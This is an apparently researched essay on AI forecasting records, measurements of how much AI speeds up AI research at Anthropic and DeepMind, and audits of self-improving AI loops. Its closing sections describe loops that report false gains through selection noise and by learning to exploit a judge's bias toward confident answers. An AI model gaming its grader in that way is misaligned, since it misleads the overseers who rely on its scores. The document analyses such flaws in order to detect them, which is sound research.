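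In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the team's estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of predictions, since the team had dropped the older ones about mid-2025 benchmarks, including its big miss on SWE-bench. Its largest error was on how many Americans would name AI as a top concern. The team had also expected China to merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

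No other scenario this detailed from early 2025 seems to have come closer on AI's abilities. This one still predicted faster progress than occurred on most of them, and the people who wrote it also chose what to grade and how.

### Sceptics' predictions

Sceptics have published fewer forecasts that anyone can score. *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, is one of the more specific. It predicts that no known way of improving LLMs will lead to AGI. It gives few dates and no probabilities for its main claims, but several of them can be compared with what happened.

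The writer predicted that reports of AI models producing innovations on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 contradicts this. The writer also expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to AI "solving" mathematics. "Solving" is too vague to score, but the hundreds of open problems that AI has settled are strong evidence against this prediction.

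The writer was too optimistic in expecting AI models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, when the best score was about 41%. The writer also predicted that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over well to fields where answers are hard to check, and that has held up better. In METR's November 2026 tests, staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It is too early to score the main forecast, that LLMs will be useful tools in the 2030s but not AGI.

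The writer also said that the post's other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. Stating in advance what would change one's mind is good practice, but the writer gave no threshold for counting mathematics as solved. Readers therefore can't tell whether events in 2026 refuted the forecast or met the exception.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Schmidt turned out to be one of the few people who were right. Marcus's ten-task bet with Miles Brundage is a better test of Marcus's views, because it has a threshold and a deadline at the end of 2027. Bets can also show how likely the bettors think an outcome is. Someone who risks $900 to win $100 needs a 90% chance of winning to break even on average. Small stakes reveal less, since a public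 figure may accept poor odds for the publicity.

So far, sceptics have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve at mathematics and coding. Those who expected little visible change in the wider economy by 2026 were right, but most people who expected fast progress in AI also expected this.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial prices reflect forecasts by people with money at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) summarises their reasoning that saving is less important if the future brings either abundance or extinction. When people save less and borrow more, interest rates rise.

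A standard formula for the real interest rate r, the rate after inflation, makes the argument more precise:

> r = δ + θg − ½θ²σ²

δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and σ is their uncertainty about that growth. θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 2, one more percentage point of expected growth raises r by two points. An annual 1% risk of extinction works like extra impatience and raises r by one point. Uncertainty lowers r, because people save in case things go badly. If σ rises from zero to 10%, r falls by two points, which would cancel the effect of the extra point of growth.

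Sceptics have used the argument too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites interest rates and share prices as evidence that investors didn't expect AGI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, including those on inflation-protected bonds, which track real rates. The simple argument predicts that yields would rise on good news about the pace of AI progress, but the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news as judged by a crowdsourced forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models, which is hard to explain with a single account of AI and growth.

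In the paper's 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls as a sign that investors expected less consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes were less likely, and found little role for uncertainty. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, by the investment firm PIMCO, offers another explanation, that AI may increase precautionary saving and improve expectations about government finances. The two explanations conflict over how much uncertainty matters. Under both, investors seem to react to AI news, but the direction of their reaction doesn't show how likely they think transformative AI is.

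A low interest rate is also weak evidence that investors dismiss AGI. If investors see a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% a year for the last decade of a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end, the bond's yield rises by only about 0.2 percentage points, with θ equal to 1. News about inflation or government borrowing can easily move yields by more. In addition, investors who expect extinction can't collect on that bet if they turn out to be right.

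### What a track record is worth

The choice of questions can determine who looks accurate. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by August only one of the five that had come due was correct. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd looked mainly at panel and survey forecasts and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. These findings can both be right, because people become known for bold predictions, while panels report a median that leaves out the boldest answers.

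Vague wording lets graders reach different verdicts on nearly the same claim. The Ledger counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025 as a miss. The *AI 2027* team graded its own statement that AIs would "function more like employees" that year as fairly accurate. Hit rates without probabilities are also a weak measure, because anyone can raise theirs by making safer predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, but nobody can tell whether that 48% hit rate is good without knowing how likely each forecast seemed beforehand.

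Correlated questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. Ten benchmark questions with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent questions. All four AI questions in the 2022 tournament depended on the same advances in language models, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four. Similarly, forecasters who guessed in early 2025 that the faster trend would continue now look right about almost everything, but they may have made only one good guess.

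Skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't necessarily carry over to other subjects. The survey respondents were close on most benchmarks but missed revenue by a factor of two and public concern by a factor of three, in opposite directions. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees the same pattern in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up, unlike most of its political and cultural ones. Benchmark trends are smooth and well documented, but forecasters have much less data on how firms, voters and governments respond to AI.

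Conditional questions would directly test the connection between benchmark results and economic growth. A tournament could ask for the chance that US productivity growth will exceed 3% a year if the 50% time horizon reaches a month by 2028, and the chance if it doesn't. Two people who agree about benchmarks but disagree about the economy would have to give different answers. However, organisers can score only the forecasts whose condition comes true. AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the kinds at which their skill is still unproven.

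## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often assume that AI already helps people build better AI. As evidence, they and the AI companies cite four quantities that are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, output per employee, research uplift, and the rate at which new models become more capable. Research uplift is the factor by which AI increases the useful work researchers get done.

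AI's share of the code, output, research speed and the rate of model improvement can each rise without the next one rising. A programmer who leaves all the typing to AI may spend the time saved on checking and fixing the result, so AI's share of the code goes up but output doesn't. Output is usually measured by a count, such as lines of code, and a team can double its lines without speeding up its research if it writes longer programs or tools that nobody needs. Even if AI does speed up research, models may not improve at the same rate. Researchers who set up experiments twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run them, and part of each new model's advantage comes from a larger training run. Models can also improve faster without any help from AI, because a company hired more people or bought more computers.

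### Trials with developers

Uplift is the difference between work done with AI and the same work done without it, but only one of the two can be observed for any given task. A randomised trial instead compares tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own open-source projects, AI was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it where they expected it to help most, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

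Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), as METR restated in a February 2026 update. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Among the ten who completed tasks both with and without AI, AI-assisted changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Anyone who tracked only AI's share of the code or the lines per task would have concluded that AI was helping, although it slowed these developers down. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to developers who knew their code very well and so needed less help than most.

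In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the central estimates are probably a poor guide to the real effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

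Some people refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The average saving is 27.5%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure 5%. Some participants also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and those who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing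 to do tedious work by hand.

The refusals are only weak evidence of a large speed-up, because developers in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Still, METR thinks it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before.

METR has proposed several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments should make people more willing to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task prevents them from choosing tasks that suit AI, but provides less information about their ordinary work. Assigning AI to whole developers, rather than to individual tasks, removes the reason to withhold particular tasks. But people who don't want to work without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

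### Asking people

A survey doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day on core work at the old pace. In the other half, she uses AI to build dashboards that would have taken 40 hours by hand. She has done 44 hours' worth of work in 8 hours, a speed-up of 5.5. But without AI, she would never have spent 40 hours on dashboards. If they are worth only as much as the four hours of core work they replaced, she has produced the same value as before.

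The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed. On three questions about value, the median reported increases were between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents also estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3 times a year earlier, when METR's trial measured a slowdown, though in different people.

METR's staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR advises AI companies to ask managers how much more value their staff produce, rather than asking the staff how much faster they are.

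Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a staff survey as evidence. METR reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but because of other evidence that appeared after the report.

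A larger poll in March covered 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research gives one straightforward meaning of a fourfold gain: Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI help but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers this equivalence very unlikely to hold.

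### Counting code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's impressions. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 amount. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

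Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise still implies that AI more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His simplest model treats research output Y as a product of the amount of code c and the amount of other work n:

> Y = c^β × n^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With β at one half, that is √8, or about 2.8.

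This formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. Other work might instead be a bottleneck, as when someone has plenty of left shoes and few right ones. Or code might replace it easily, as margarine replaces butter. Economists express this with a number σ, which is zero for shoes, 1 in the formula above and higher for butter and margarine. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code implies for different values of σ, assuming that researchers divide their time in the most productive way:

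| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If other work is a bottleneck, researchers move most of their time into it. The amount of code could then have grown eightfold only if coding became extremely fast, which freed a lot of time for everything else. If code replaces other work, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. In both cases, the uplift is just under or just over three.

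The result depends much more on β, which Kwa fixed at one half for simplicity. The simple formula would give an uplift of 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time on coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. The uplift exceeds two only if coding took up more than a third of their time.

Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, such as the code for large experiments, and got an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7. A more serious problem is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough central estimate from the 2025 trial is 1.83 times as many lines. If that holds for Anthropic's code, the real increase in code was 4.4-fold, and the same version of the model gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.1.

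Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. But he concedes that code may grow longer still if researchers no longer have time to read it. They may also write code that adds little to research, because it's now easy or fun. At METR, for example, people have redone all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

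### Skill at research

Kwa's estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. Anthropic also tested how well Claude does other parts of research, starting with experiments in which people set the goal. In one test, Claude gets a program that trains a small model and must make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

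Claude agents also worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

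To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the researcher's or the model's suggestion was better. Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

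Anthropic chose these moments because the researchers had made mistakes, so a score of 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between the two models is more informative, because both were tested on the same cases. However, the judge came from the same family of models and may have favoured the same choices.

### From faster researchers to better models

Even an accurate measure of research uplift wouldn't directly give the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested a rough formula for software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods:

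> software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Doubling labour alone would then speed up software progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Capabilities also depend on the computing power used for training. Suppose that growth in training compute normally provides half of all progress and software the other half. If both kinds of computing power keep growing as before, different levels of researcher uplift have these effects:

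| Researcher uplift | Software progress | Capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 (Anthropic's March poll) | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

"AI has doubled our speed" could therefore mean an uplift of 2, 3.5 or 7.4, depending on whether it refers to the researchers, the software or the models. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that the speed-up in its overall progress was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling. A fourfold uplift is compatible with that statement if Anthropic meant the models, but not if it meant the software.

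Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by roughly four to nine to double the rate of capability progress. She thinks the multiple needed might be closer to ten by late 2026, because researchers who work faster use up the easy improvements sooner, and later ones take more work.

### Trends in the results

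Another approach is to measure the output of research and check whether its pace has changed. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this in August 2026 with public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records don't depend on what people believe about their own productivity. But discoveries may increase only because more people are looking for them, or because researchers have turned to problems that suit AI.

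Trends in capabilities have a similar weakness. Epoch AI studied the recent acceleration in its own index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. It found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration even if people did all the research behind it.

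In November 2026, OpenAI published a more direct record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which showed the loss of the company's base models on unseen OpenAI code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Loss is useful here because it changes smoothly and doesn't depend on whether a model passes or fails particular tasks. Standard scaling laws also predict that each further increase in computing power lowers loss by less, so progress should have slowed. The record is therefore strong evidence that something changed at OpenAI. It doesn't show what changed, since better data, a new network design or more researchers could also lower the loss. It also doesn't mean that the models' abilities are growing seven times faster, because a given drop in loss doesn't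 correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Working out the cause requires data from inside a company. Anthropic gave METR such data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

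METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The evidence it could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

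Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing METR's other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 may be too low for Anthropic.

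The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz reports that the system card (technical report) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put the factor at about 1.7, and that including newer unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Including the unreleased models also helps to answer the objection that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised that possibility because it describes Mythos as part of a new and larger class of models. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits METR's graph quite well. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts because a one-off jump is little evidence of how fast progress will be next year.

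METR then considered why progress had sped up, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It judged that other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was causing about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

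EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this question and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those answers little weight because people had voted with emoji, probably without much thought.

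The 80% is a share of the extra progress, not of all progress. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. If training compute still provides 0.5, AI raised the software part from 0.7 to 1.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that requires a researcher uplift of about 4. If the pace rose only to 1.4, METR's lower estimate, and AI's share is still 80%, the required uplift is about 2.2. Cotra's tenfold figure is higher mainly because she attributes the whole doubling to AI and allows for improvements becoming harder to find.

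All these figures assume that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more computers, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are a separate use of computers. Whether the rest of the acceleration also counts as "due to AI" depends on what the phrase means. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused that part indirectly. But to predict what would happen if a law capped computing power for experiments, one needs to separate the effect of the extra computers from the direct effect of AI.

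Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe and admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

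The published index figures are therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models improved faster on checkable tasks, but not good evidence for a precise factor of two. The 80% figure is an informed guess by people who saw the data. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so METR's conclusion wasn't simply what outside experts already believed.

### Anthropic's own reports

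Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than METR's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported in August that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

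A factor of 1.97 fits the description "not yet by a factor of 2", but most readers would have imagined a much lower number. METR said publicly that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The company crosses it when capabilities progress, or seem about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently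 meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company already has.

These judgements depend partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once progressed 20% faster than that average for long enough to count as sustained, it would now need to reach 2.4 times the average to cross the threshold.

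### Google DeepMind's different result

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

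DeepMind's researchers may have gained less from AI. An uplift of 1.5 would make a real difference to their work, but under the assumptions in the table above it would speed up capability progress by only about 12%. An index based on a handful of models a year would probably not detect that. DeepMind could truthfully report both that AI helps its staff and that its models are improving at the usual pace.

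The companies also used different indexes and starting periods. A slow stretch at Anthropic before October 2025 would make its later progress look faster. The companies may also classify the same cause differently. If AI lets researchers prepare more experiments and their company buys computers to run them, one company might credit the result to AI and another to computing power.

Anthropic and DeepMind could settle the matter by testing their models on the same new tasks, including unreleased models dated by when staff first got access to them. The comparison would use the same baseline years and include staff numbers and the computing power used for training and experiments. If Anthropic's progress had still doubled and DeepMind's had not, the difference would be real, and researchers could look for its cause in how each company uses AI.

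A company with a new internal model could also run a randomized trial, giving the model to half its research teams and making the others wait two months. It could then compare how much computing power each group's discoveries save in training. Good ideas would spread between the groups, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect, but it would not rely on researchers' estimates of their own speed.

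## Testing whether a self-improving system improves at improving

Measuring whether AI speeds up a whole company's research is hard because nobody can rerun the year without AI. A small improvement loop is easier to study because researchers can rerun it under different conditions. In such a loop, a program changes an AI system, tests the result and keeps the changes that score best. By October 2026, dozens of papers had described such loops as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Most of them show that the last system is better than the first, but it takes a different experiment to show that the loop has also become better at improving.

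### Training a model on its own output

In the simplest loop, a model writes text and a successor trains on it. If the first model gives texts the probabilities Q and the successor gives them R, the successor's average loss is

> H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term measures how unpredictable the first model's text is, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. With unlimited text and perfect training, the loop produces no improvement.

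When a model learns from a limited amount of its predecessor's text, its word frequencies drift. Suppose a model uses a rare word 1% of the time, and its successor copies the word frequencies in 100 samples. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the word appears in none of them, and then no later generation can produce it. If the word appears three times, the successor uses it three times as often as its predecessor did, and nothing corrects the error.

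Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random samples from a model differ. If each generation trains on N samples from the one before, diversity falls on average by 1/N of its current value per generation. With 100 samples, half of it is gone after 69 generations, and eventually the model produces only one output. Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse.

Keeping the old data limits the loss of diversity. If each generation adds 100 new samples to the original 100 and nothing is discarded, the new samples make up half of the data in the first generation, a third in the second and a quarter in the third, so they shift the frequencies less each time. The total expected loss then stays below about 0.6%, however many generations follow.

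Experiments with real models are consistent with this. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a small language model got worse over several generations when each generation was trained on text from the one before, and that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of small models on short stories. Errors grew when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but not when they were added to it.

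Even a shrinking share of real data can close the gap between a model and reality. In Zenil and colleagues' model, a share α of outside data multiplies that gap by 1 − α each generation. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on reduce the gap to a hundredth after 99 generations. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, and about half the gap always remains. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction, so anyone claiming that models will collapse once most text online is synthetic needs to specify what happens to the older text.

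### A standard from outside the loop

Avoiding collapse only keeps a model from getting worse. Zenil and colleagues argue that improvement also needs a criterion from outside the model's own output, because without one, nothing distinguishes a better successor from one that is merely different.

A proof checker supplies such a criterion in mathematics, since it rejects an invalid step however confident the model is. In chess or Go, a program can generate all its own games, but the rules determine the winner. When a model rewrites a program to run faster, a clock and a set of tests can measure the result. In science, experiments supply the criterion, and they also provide facts that the system couldn't have worked out. People don't need to write any of the training data in these cases.

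No computation can create information about the outside world that its inputs didn't contain. This theorem is a common objection to self-improvement, but it doesn't rule out much improvement. A self-improving system can't discover a drug's side effects just by working out the consequences of what it already has, but it can get much better at Go that way. The rules of Go fit on a page and determine which moves are best, yet finding good moves takes an enormous amount of computation.

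Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity are "not near" without "symbolic model synthesis". But they define that term broadly enough to cover any system, including a neural network, that builds and tests explicit programs, equations or rules. They say that Fable and Astra already incorporate it, though they consider these systems still limited. Their result therefore rules out improvement by pure self-imitation, but the laboratories aren't relying on that when they train models on answers that a program can check.

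Their more serious concern is that a system improving across many fields may also have to improve its own tests. There is little evidence on this so far, because most loops work in fields where success is easy to check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, counted 55 loops across 22 fields and sorted the fields into five levels by how hard it is to verify success, from running a test to asking experts for a judgement. All but two of the loops were on the three easiest levels, and eight fields had no loop.

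### Five claims and the evidence for each

An outside criterion makes improvement possible, but a paper still has to show that improvement happened and what kind it was. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) separates product claims, which concern the final system, from process claims, which concern the loop that made it. The paper uses "improver" for the part of a system that proposes changes. Development scores are the scores that guide the loop's choices, and an audit is a test that plays no part in those choices.

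| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first | An audit of both on unused tasks, with an independent grader and equal budgets |
| Accumulation | Gains build up over the rounds | The same audit after each round |
| Repeatability | The loop would produce gains again | At least two complete reruns, each audited |
| Better improver | A later improver gets more out of a given system than an earlier one | A swap test, which runs both from the same start with the same budget |
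| Compounding | The improver's gains are themselves growing | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

A loop can satisfy the first three rows even if its improver never changes, and many useful loops do. Only the last two rows concern what Good had in mind in 1965, a machine that gets better at designing machines. An improver might also get better in a run whose gains don't accumulate, for instance if the system it works on is already close to its limit.

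### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen, Zhu and Zheng show how easily a useless loop can look successful. Suppose a loop tests a system and then 99 proposed changes, none of which makes any difference. Every score is the same true ability plus independent random noise, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the highest of three, and so on. The expected number of accepted proposals is

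> 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 100 noisy scores. If the noise follows a bell curve, this score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the loop would report a gain of 5 points after accepting about four useless proposals, and the graph of its best score would never go down. A fresh test would show no gain on average. With 1,000 useless proposals, the loop would accept an average of 6.5 and report a gain of about 3.2 standard deviations.

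These figures are a reference point, not a correction to subtract from real results. A real loop usually scores its candidates on the same test, so a question that happens to favor one may favor them all. If their errors were identical, the loop would accept none of them.

The best protection against false gains is a final test on tasks that were not used to make any choice, including which version to report. Researchers can also run the loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much the system appears to improve without useful guidance, or accept only changes that raise the score by more than random variation would explain. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which a stricter acceptance rule cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero.

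They also found signs of this selection effect in published work. Researchers retested 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Another system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 coding tasks it used for selection. The same program gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. Those benchmarks may leave less room for improvement, but anyone who saw only the first result would have expected much larger gains.

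### Graders that share a bias

New tasks don't help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Suppose the judge gives confident, detailed answers 10 points more than they deserve. The loop learns to write such answers, and its score rises by 10 points with no gain in accuracy. If the final grader has half the same bias, it will report a gain of 5 points, even on questions the system has never encountered. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the general rule as

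> audited gain = true gain + λ × (rise in the judge's bias)

where λ is 0 for a grader that doesn't share the bias and 1 for one that shares all of it. More questions don't reduce this error.

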